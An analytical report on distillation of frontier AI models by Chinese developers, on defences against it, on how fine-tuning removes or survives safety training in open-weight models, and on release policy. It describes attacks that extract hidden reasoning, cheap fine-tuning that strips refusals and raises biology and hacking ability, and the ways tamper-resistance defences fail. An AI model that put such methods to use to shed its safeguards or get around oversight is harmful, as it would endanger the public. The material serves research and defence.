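Three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the broadest accusation the same month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the "core" of these companies' AI development.

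Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They say DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Both came out after the period the agencies give, and too late to have contributed to the original R1, released in January 2025. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek published later, but that wouldn't resolve the conflict with the stated period. The error makes the advisory weak evidence about which American model contributed to which Chinese one, though it doesn't show that the campaigns never happened.

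The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. That is possible, but Anthropic released Fable 5 only about five weeks before Moonshot launched K3. Epoch AI considers three months a plausible length for a new training run, so Moonshot probably added any Fable data late in K3's training.

DeepSeek's researchers had responded to an earlier accusation in the version of their R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. They said they had not deliberately trained the underlying model on OpenAI's outputs, but web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Johnson asked Moonshot about OpenAI's September claims, but the article includes no reply.

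### How much distillation explains

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' work. CNAS similarly argues that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for the companies to put so much effort into something that didn't benefit them. This is good evidence that distillation is worth the effort, but much weaker evidence about how the companies would have done without it, since distillation could be worthwhile even if they could have reached the same capabilities more slowly by other means.

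Lambert assumes that each exchange with Claude contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, so the 16 million exchanges would total 150–400 billion tokens, most of them MiniMax's. The Allen Institute used about 20 billion tokens for the corresponding stage of training its Olmo 3 model. Lambert thinks the larger amount could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have had a negligible effect. By the same method, DeepSeek's share comes to 1.5–3.8 billion tokens. That isn't obviously negligible, because DeepSeek trained the student models in the table above on about 4 billion tokens. But some of its exchanges with Claude were for grading, and neither estimate measures how useful the text was.

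In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that ending these campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. R1's efficiency came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, and Moonshot developed its method for coordinating many agents itself. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data gives a model a useful start, but that the large gains come from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. DeepSeek showed in its first R1 paper that a model could learn to reason this way without worked examples, though less efficiently. American companies pay human experts to write out their reasoning, and Chinese companies could do the same if they lost access to Claude and GPT.

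That substitute may be slow to set up. CNAS points out that China's industry for supplying expert training data is less developed than America's, and takes this as a sign that Chinese developers depend on distillation. The Zyphra essay argues that they haven't needed such an industry because distillation is far cheaper. The two readings differ mainly on how long a replacement would take to build, which neither side has measured.

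A White House memo of April 23 is hard to reconcile with the agencies' claim. It says that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also argued that such models' abilities may not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If distillation were both central to Chinese development and this limited, Chinese models should be weak outside the benchmarks. They do lag further on private tests than on public ones. But Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, cites the hacking skill of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as one capability that the memo's description no longer fits.

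Z.ai is also the most worrying case for the spread of dangerous capabilities. The agencies say that by mid-2026 it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, one of the two closed models whose hacking ability had jumped that April. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 made a similar jump in August, entirely through later training, the stage at which developers use most distilled data. The timing suggests that distillation may have contributed, but Z.ai's own reinforcement learning could also explain the jump.

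### Experiments

Measuring the gain from distillation directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that nobody outside the companies has the data and that two full-scale training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The available experiments are smaller.

In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained several small models on mathematics problems. In almost every case, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy more than distillation alone, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best. Distillation helped by widening the range of problems the student could solve given many attempts, which gave reinforcement learning more successes to build on. This fits the view in the Zyphra essay that distilled data is mainly a good start. They tested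 the combined method only on models with up to 3 billion weights, so the result may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

*OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes an OpenAI experiment on hacking skills. Two copies of one student model learned from a model of the GPT-6 Astra class as it did programming and defensive security work. One copy trained on the reasoning summaries that customers see, and the other on the full reasoning. OpenAI then gave both a little reinforcement learning. The scores below are for the largest amount of reasoning the students could use on a test.

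| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Although the training material came from defensive work, the student trained on the full reasoning became better at building attacks than the one trained on summaries. A provider that blocks only harmful requests could therefore still pass on a harmful skill. At a much smaller reasoning budget, however, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench, 18.0% to 13.6%. The reported scores also don't include a student that received no Astra data, so they show the effect of hiding the reasoning but not how much distillation adds overall.

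Epoch AI's estimate draws on several weaker comparisons. It starts from the fact that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's "weak" guess is that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold but does not close it. Developers also learn from each other's research, but Epoch AI expects this to help the richer companies nearly as much as the poorer ones.

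The earlier formula for followers converts this guess into a delay. In its example, where useful computation grew tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget was 12 months behind. If distillation makes that developer's computing power go three times as far, the lag falls to log(1/0.3) / log 10 = 0.52 years, or about six months. Stopping distillation completely would therefore set the developer back about six months. This figure is rough, because the growth rate is invented and the threefold gain is only one reading of "several". It is also too high if the developer could replace some of the lost data. Still, six months is about as long as the whole measured lag between closed and open-weight models, so distillation is worth limiting even if Fedasiuk is right that Chinese progress would continue without it.

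### Checking accounts and spotting patterns

A provider can require more proof of its customers' identities. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which distillers exploited most often. Honest students and researchers now also face those checks, and resellers can hire people with real identities to pass them.

Banning accounts raises a distiller's costs but does not necessarily stop the distillation. By Anthropic's figures, each fraudulent account made about 690 exchanges on average. If a replacement account cost $20 (an illustrative price), replacing all 24,000 accounts would cost $480,000, which is very little compared with the cost of a training run. OpenAI now closes between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced them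 as Anthropic banned them.

Distillation is hard to detect from individual requests, because a distiller may ask for a careful data analysis with complete reasoning, just as an ordinary customer would. In OpenAI's July case, the 4,000 users sent an average of four suspicious prompts each over two days. Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and thousands of variations on one prompt.

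Detection also catches honest users. Anthropic says its defences wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Suppose the rate is exactly 0.1%, one request in 10,000 comes from a distiller, and the system catches 90% of those. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block about 100 honest ones and nine from distillers, so more than nine in ten blocked requests would be honest. Anthropic also charges for blocked requests. OpenAI's November report on its defences, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, gives no comparable error rate, according to 日本時事新聞.

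### Hiding the reasoning

The leading American developers show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. Distillers have responded by trying to trick models into revealing the full reasoning. OpenAI has tested its defences against attacking models that adapt as they go. The table gives the average success rate.

| What the attacker tries to extract | GPT-6 Astra at launch | GPT-6.2 Astra |
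|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from earlier questions | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

A sensible attacker would use whichever method works best against each model. The best method took about two attempts per success against the older model (1 / 0.54) and takes about 111 against the newer one (1 / 0.009), roughly 60 times as many. This is a large improvement, but smaller than the 270-fold fall from 54.0% to 0.2%. These figures are averages over six attacking models, and a skilled team might do better.

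Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. If distillers had been collecting 150–400 billion tokens, a 90% cut would leave them 15–40 billion, several times what DeepSeek used to distill R1 into its student models. A 99% cut would leave 1.5–4 billion, at most about the amount DeepSeek used.

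Javaheri and colleagues doubt that summaries protect much. After reinforcement learning, their students did about as well with material that ordinary customers can see as with full reasoning. But OpenAI's student did clearly worse with summaries. The experiments used different subjects, models and ways of preparing the summaries. OpenAI gave its students only light reinforcement learning, so a well-equipped distiller might close more of the gap. Hiding a model's reasoning also doesn't stop a distiller from using the model as a grader.

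The protection causes problems for honest developers. With OpenAI's newer models, software that shortens or edits the earlier part of a conversation loses the reasoning that came after the edit. The model then has to work things out again, which costs more, takes longer and can make the answers worse. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise agents. It is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, O'Shei argues, and seeing it can let users stop the agent before it does something destructive.

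### Altering the answers

The three agencies recommend that companies "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. Javaheri and colleagues tested a defence of this type, which alters the teacher's answers to try to spoil a student's training. It looked effective right after distillation, but after reinforcement learning, students trained on lightly or moderately altered answers were almost as good as those trained on normal ones.

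The light alteration cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, which the researchers think is already too much for a commercial service. The moderate one cut it by 30%, and the heaviest by 86%. Only the heaviest did lasting damage to the student, because the teacher itself had become so bad.

If a provider altered only suspicious traffic, most customers would be unaffected. But those it wrongly suspected would be worse off than if it had blocked them, because they might act on a subtly wrong answer instead of knowing to try again or complain. The agencies report that distillers already test the quality of the answers they receive to detect such countermeasures.

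### Resold access and published outputs

Many requests don't reach the developer directly. Customers can use Claude or GPT through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, or through routing services that offer many companies' models under one account. In China, a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations" gets around geographic limits. A distiller can split a campaign among all of these, so each company sees only a small part of it.

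Developers share warning signs of distillation with each other and with cloud providers, partly through an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, but privacy promises limit how much they can share. Amazon guarantees its cloud customers that it won't pass their prompts and answers to the companies that made the models. If Amazon dropped that guarantee, distillers would be easier to find, but hospitals and law firms would lose a reason to trust the service. On November 20, OpenAI began requiring anyone who resells direct access to its models to get approval first. Resellers that already break the rules will probably ignore this requirement, so the vetting will mostly affect honest ones.

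Account checks don't apply to an answer once it leaves the service. Customers publish answers on websites, where other developers collect them. DeepSeek said this had happened with its training data. This also makes it hard to prove from a student model's behaviour that it was distilled. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, but traces of another model's style might come from a secret campaign or from the public web.

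A student model released with open weights can serve as a teacher for other models. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has distilled an ability from an American model, others can freely distil it from that developer's model. American providers would have to stop nearly every distiller to prevent this secondary spread, because one success followed by an open release is enough to cause it.

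To prevent distillation, a developer could offer its best models only inside its own products or only to selected customers. This would protect the models but deny them to most people who want to use them legitimately. Lambert doubts that any leading company will stop selling programmable access, which other businesses use to build their own software.

### Sanctions

Because technical measures mostly make distillation more expensive, some American officials want legal penalties too. On July 21, Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies found to have built their models on "theft". The proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in April, would direct the government to identify and punish the companies responsible. OpenAI supports legislation of this kind, along with tighter controls on chip exports. Lawfare doubted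 in the spring that the White House's plan would frighten Chinese developers.

Fedasiuk wants sanctions to target large-scale fraud, such as fake accounts and false identities, and to leave distillation itself legal. Nearly every AI company distils, usually from its own models. A ban would be unenforceable because any paying customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and it would protect two or three leading companies from everyone else who wants to build on their work.

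Even narrow sanctions would affect people who had no part in the fraud. Many American programmers and businesses use Chinese open-weight models and might have to replace them if dealing with the developer became illegal. Weights already downloaded would keep working, including for criminals, who have less reason to worry about sanctions. Penalties therefore could not reverse a past campaign, and they could discourage future ones only if they fell on the right company. To target penalties correctly, the government would need stronger public evidence than OpenAI gave for its claim about Moonshot, and a more careful chronology than the one in the agencies' advisory.

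## Whether safeguards survive fine-tuning

Once someone has a model's weights, the only safeguards left are those the developer trained into the model, and further training can undo them. Fine-tuning can remove refusals from a model that already has a harmful capability. It can also add a capability the model lacked, which usually takes much more money and skill.

### Removing refusals

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, a long first stage in which it learns to predict ordinary text. The developer then trains it to refuse certain requests, in a much shorter stage that mostly changes how the model uses that knowledge. An attacker who wants to remove the refusals therefore doesn't have to teach the model any biology or hacking. The refusal behavior is also fairly general, so training on a few examples of compliance can weaken it across many subjects.

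Gomes cites experiments from 2024 in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to compromise a model's safety training. This worked on Llama 2, an open-weight model, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. Gomes concludes that restricting open weights doesn't fix the central weakness. That seems too strong, because a company that hosts fine-tuning can inspect the training data, ban the customer or stop offering the service. Attackers can disguise harmful data to pass inspection, but they face none of these controls if they have the weights.

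Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues point out that common, harmless datasets sometimes erode a model's safety training, so a company that adapts a model to its own work may make it less safe without noticing.

### Adding a capability

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds of fine-tuning on OpenAI's gpt-oss before its release. They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, good training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

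The researchers easily reduced the model's refusal rate to nearly zero by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, and its general abilities stayed intact. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests, but most of the improvement came from removing refusals and training the model to use a web browser. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the estimated score of human experts. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training on data made for that purpose.

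For hacking, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 competition puzzles. Its score on harder, professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. Without hints, neither it nor OpenAI's closed model o3 completed any of five simulated network attacks. The model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in such general skills, so a little more training on hacking made hardly any difference.

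OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed these tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

This is good evidence about gpt-oss and the training methods of August 2025, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning can never add much hacking ability. A year later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became much better at hacking through later training alone. The gain depends on the base model's unused ability and on the data and skill of whoever trains it. Wallace and colleagues also list reasons why they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training dataset was small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple tools, and they did not add back the dangerous documents that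 OpenAI had filtered out of the model's pretraining data.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Knowledge is hard to remove from a finished model, so a developer can try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens.

The filter first searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. The stricter version discarded every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a more selective version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last part of training and put some of them back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

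The researchers then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. They excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. (On the original test, always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%.)

The filtered models knew much less of this biology than a model trained on everything, and they did about as well on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They also substantially resisted adversarial fine-tuning on the missing subject, even after 10,000 steps (weight updates) and about 300 million tokens. Earlier methods, which developers apply after pretraining, had withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

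This attack still takes little computing. It ran for about 17 hours on two AI chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an illustrative $3 per chip-hour. The data may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection of about 24,000 scientific documents, whose makers had spent over $200,000 on it and its accompanying tests. Material on real weapons might be harder to assemble, because few people have the expertise and they may be unwilling to help. But nobody has measured how good an attacker's data would have to be.

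Filtering did not stop models from answering well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. A second defence, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, did prevent this. However, no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages. A search tool could supply them automatically. The researchers reply that the model adds little, because anyone who can find the right passage could read it without a model. That is fair for a single fact, but less so for a project that requires understanding and combining many papers.

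OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) takes this as a sign that the details of a filter matter. One plausible reason for gpt-oss's scores is that halving a dataset leaves many facts in the other half or elsewhere in the training data.

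Removing individual tokens from training data, instead of whole documents, can remove more of the unwanted knowledge while preserving more of the rest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this on models with up to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A normally trained model could predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model with one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on medical exam questions, but lost only a little ability in ordinary biology and none in other subjects.

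The factor of 7,000 measures how much medical knowledge the model lacked before any attack, not how much work it takes to restore that knowledge. To measure the work, the researchers fine-tuned the models on medical text until they predicted it as well as a normal model. This took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. But for larger models, recovery took a smaller share of the computation used in pretraining. Today's leading open-weight models are hundreds of times larger than these, so an attacker might need only a small fraction of the original pretraining computation.

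Filtering works best for specialised facts that appear in few documents, and poorly for general tendencies such as offensive language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Casper and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether filtering could work for hacking. Attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge of how software fails, and a model trained without it would probably be worse at ordinary programming too.

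### Making refusals harder to remove

Developers can also train a finished model to resist later tampering. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. This suggests that unlearning mostly hides the knowledge, since a model could hardly relearn a whole subject from 100 examples.

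Claims about these defences have often failed under outside testing. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that inventors often say their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but independent testers have confirmed only several hundred. At the speed of the *Deep Ignorance* attack, about 590 steps an hour, an attacker would complete several hundred in around an hour.

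One of the stronger results of 2026 is a method called PATCHER, from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Before release, the developer repeatedly attacks a copy of its own model and trains the original to withstand the attack:

1. The developer fine-tunes a copy on harmful examples for 300 steps.
2. It records how far each weight has moved. Call the whole set of movements δ.
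3. It trains the original weights θ for up to 1,000 steps so that the model gives safe answers both as it is and with δ added.
4. It discards δ and starts again from the improved model, 15 times in all.

The training in step 3 minimises

½ L(θ + δ) + ½ L(θ)

where L is the loss on safe answers, which is low when the model finds those answers likely. Earlier methods usually simulated much shorter attacks or had to compute a new one for every update. PATCHER can afford longer attacks because it reuses each δ many times.

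In the main experiment, an attacker fine-tuned a small model (1.5 billion weights) for 2,000 steps on a mix of harmful examples and mathematics problems. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model then fully answered, averaged over three sets of test questions.

| Source of the attacker's harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection the defender used | 51% | 21% | 59% |
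| Second collection | 56% | 35% | 38% |
| Third collection | 57% | 48% | 16% |

PATCHER helps a good deal when the attacker's data resembles the data the defender practised on, but much less when it doesn't. Real attackers can choose their data after seeing the model. Even in the best case, the model answered about a fifth of the harmful requests, so an attacker could often succeed by rephrasing the request.

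Attackers can also train for longer. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six other defences to four open-weight models, then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, which set the size of each update. Some of the defences try to make harmful training ineffective, while others try to make it ruin the model's general ability, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

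In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start, with harmfulness rising by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, every defended version finished within about 0.01 of the undefended one. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in several runs the attacker recovered harmful answers only by damaging the model's general ability. The runs did not include PATCHER, which may hold up better.

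Simulating a longer attack doesn't solve this problem, because the developer has to stop training at some point and release the model, after which the attacker decides how long to fine-tune it.

Hossain and colleagues varied the type of attack instead. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 models, five of which had special defences, and searched for the best settings for each combination. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on the same scale from 0 to 1. An attacker needs only one method that works, so high average resistance across the nine would have been weak evidence that a model was safe.

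These defences may still deter people with little time or skill. As Casper and colleagues put it, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them burdensome. But this only helps if each person has to remove them separately.

### Modified copies

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) predicts that many users will lack the skill or motivation to remove safeguards, but they need neither if someone else publishes a copy without them. Suppose 500 people can remove a model's safeguards and each has an independent 1% chance of publishing the result. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%.

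Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups by what they can do with a released model:

| Group | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model and use published tricks to get past its refusals |
| Skilled developers | Modify it on one machine with public tools |
| Professional teams | Retrain all its weights and build agents around it |
| Well-resourced actors | Match the developer's own expertise, data and computing power |

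The more capable groups lower in this table can pass abilities up to ordinary users by sharing modified copies, but not every group shares its work. A hobbyist may publish a model with its safeguards removed to get attention, while an intelligence agency has strong reason to keep its version private. To estimate what ordinary criminals will be able to do, a developer should therefore consider the best modification that somebody would publish, which may be much weaker than what a state could achieve.

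Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The count is weak evidence of how much harm these models do. Many are probably variants of the same few models, and a model that was never very capable isn't much of a threat without safeguards. Some people also have good reasons to remove refusals. The search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 that would answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors, and Hugging Face's investigators needed a model that would read attack commands.

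The best-documented harm is synthetic child sexual abuse material. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it. This doesn't require a model close to the best available, so the abuse can continue with old models even if the leading ones spread slowly. It is also hard to trace, because people who run a model on their own computers can remove the watermarks that would identify its images.

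People who modify a popular model can reach many users. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model was downloaded from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Flaws in a widely used base model can also persist in applications built on it, even after the model's developer publishes a correction.

### How much a released model can improve

Fine-tuning can also draw out abilities nobody knew a model had. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues at Stanford University found that about 1,000 worked examples could teach an existing model to reason at length before answering, which made it much better at difficult mathematics. The examples probably taught it to make better use of what it had already learned, since so few can't have taught it much new mathematics. That would explain why the training was nearly as cheap as removing refusals. Safety tests on the day of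 that model's release would have missed the gain, because the method came later.

Other improvements leave the weights unchanged. Better software tools can help a model keep track of a long task, a search engine can supply facts it never learned, and cheaper chips let an attacker make more attempts. A model that never refuses a request but can't carry out a long plan may become dangerous when somebody connects it to better tools.

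A developer can allow for this by requiring a released model to stay well below the level it considers dangerous. Let *D* be that level on some test, *g* the gain an attacker could get immediately by fine-tuning, and *m* the further gain per year from methods that people have yet to invent. For a model to stay below *D* for *t* years, its score at release has to be below

*D* − *g* − *mt*

With invented values of *g* = 5 points, *m* = 6 points a year and *t* = 1.5 years, the margin is 5 + 6 × 1.5 = 14 points. If *D* is 60, the developer should release only models that score below 46.

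The value of *t* is the hardest to choose, because downloaded weights last indefinitely. A developer might argue for counting only the period before somebody else releases a comparable model, since its own release adds little risk after that. If the comparable release comes six months later, the margin shrinks to 8 points. This argument depends on rivals behaving as predicted, and it leads to the same ratchet as before if every developer uses it.

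The immediate gain *g* is easier to estimate, at least roughly. Tse and colleagues want developers to test the most dangerous version of a model that a well-resourced actor could produce, and to set a lower threshold of tested capability for calling a model dangerous if its weights are open. They also report that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. A fixed margin based on small models would therefore be too narrow for large ones.

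The estimate also depends on the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* recommends that developers state their assumptions before testing, including the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, money and time. A finding that fine-tuning added little means something quite different after a weekend with public tools than after a million-dollar training run. Even a thorough test gives only a lower limit on what attackers could achieve, because someone may later find a better method.

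The right margin probably also differs by subject. For hacking, developers should leave a wide margin, because they have little evidence that filtering works and Z.ai's experience shows that later training can produce large gains. For biology, careful filtering could justify a narrower margin if it works as well on large models as on small ones. Developers can keep testing released models as new methods appear. They can't recall the weights, but they can warn defenders when an old model turns out to be more capable than they thought.

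## Whether developers will hold back open releases

A developer that withholds a dangerous model slows the spread of its capabilities only if every other developer with a comparable model also withholds, because the capabilities become public as soon as one of them publishes its model.

If five developers could each publish such a model, and each independently withholds it with probability 0.9, the probability that all five withhold it is 0.9^5, or 0.59. With ten developers, the probability falls to 0.35. For all five to withhold it with probability 0.9, each would have to withhold it with probability 0.98.

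The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even if every developer wants only to do good, because each has to estimate whether a release would help or harm, and the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Suppose a release would do harm worth −1 on some scale, and each developer's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the release beneficial, and the chance that at least one of five makes this mistake is 58%. Requiring a majority vote among the five before release would reduce the chance to 3%, but AI developers hold no such vote.

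The developers are unlikely to decide independently. Most leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so one decision in Beijing could hold several of them back together, and a serious incident could make them all cautious at once. If each of the five has a 90% chance of withholding and they always decide alike, the chance that all withhold is also 90%. Competition has the opposite effect, because a developer gets more attention for releasing a model when its rivals hold back. If at most one developer ever released, the chance that all withhold would be 1 − 5 × 0.1, or 50%. The chance therefore ranges from 50% to 90%, depending on how the decisions are linked.

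### The Kimi K3 release

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and at first offered it only as a hosted service. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, most of them in 896 groups called experts, 16 of which process each token. Within a day it replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for website coding, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). But Moonshot ranked K3 behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 overall.

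Moonshot then released Kimi K3's weights on July 27 as a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The same day, it published a technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure, and the model's licence lets people modify and fine-tune it (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*).

The public evidence on misuse includes the British and American government assessment described earlier, which found that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking but that its safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development" (quoted in Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). The eleven days of hosted access gave outsiders some time to test the model before the release of its weights, which nobody could reverse. But Moonshot had promised when it launched the service to release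 the weights by July 27, so holding them back after a bad result would have meant breaking a public promise.

### The dispute in Washington

By July 20 American officials were again discussing how to keep companies from using Chinese models. 观察者网's *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (2026), a Chinese retelling of an Axios report, lists what the administration had considered the year before:

- putting several Chinese AI developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would block American access to their technology without a licence;
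- official warnings about the developers from the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office;
- an executive order that would let American companies use Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accepted liability for data leaks;
- a Commerce Department rule against Chinese open-weight models, based on its powers over supply-chain security.

The department had circulated a draft of the last one, but officials who feared it would harm innovation stopped it. K3's success and the departure of some of those officials revived the idea. White House officials also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's best model, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026). On the other side, David Sacks complained that the leading closed developers already formed a duopoly by revenue, and on July 24 Microsoft and other companies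 published their letter defending open weights.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* points out that the administration favours open models as long as American companies provide them. A ban based on nationality would do little to prevent misuse, since a criminal can use an American open-weight model as well as a Chinese one. It would make more sense as a measure against commercial dependence or hidden flaws in foreign software.

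### What the law requires

The United States has no rule against publishing weights. In January 2025 the government issued a rule that would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models. It exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) concludes that Washington has no legal tool for controlling published weights. The measures Washington considered in 2025 would limit what Americans may use but would not stop a company in Beijing from publishing weights.

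The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, doesn't fill this gap. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The six include Meta and Nvidia, which publish open-weight models, but no Chinese developer.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't forbid open release. It exempts open-weight models from some documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open.

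China has gone furthest towards a licensing rule. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the other 26 (Yicai's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026)). It covers models containing restricted technology when they are deployed abroad, but not access through websites, apps or APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Exporters of open-source technology would get a simplified licence, and anything already public would be exempt. Consultation closed on November 15, and exporters had to register certain transfers in the meantime.

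The draft's cyber provisions could matter most for dangerous capabilities. They would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities (EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026)). A general-purpose model can do both. If the ministries apply the provisions to such models, a successor to GLM-5.3 might need a licence or be impossible to publish. The effect on open weights will be small if the provisions are applied only to specialised hacking tools. In either case, they would probably not affect GLM-5.3 itself, because its weights are already public.

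### Whether Beijing will restrict releases

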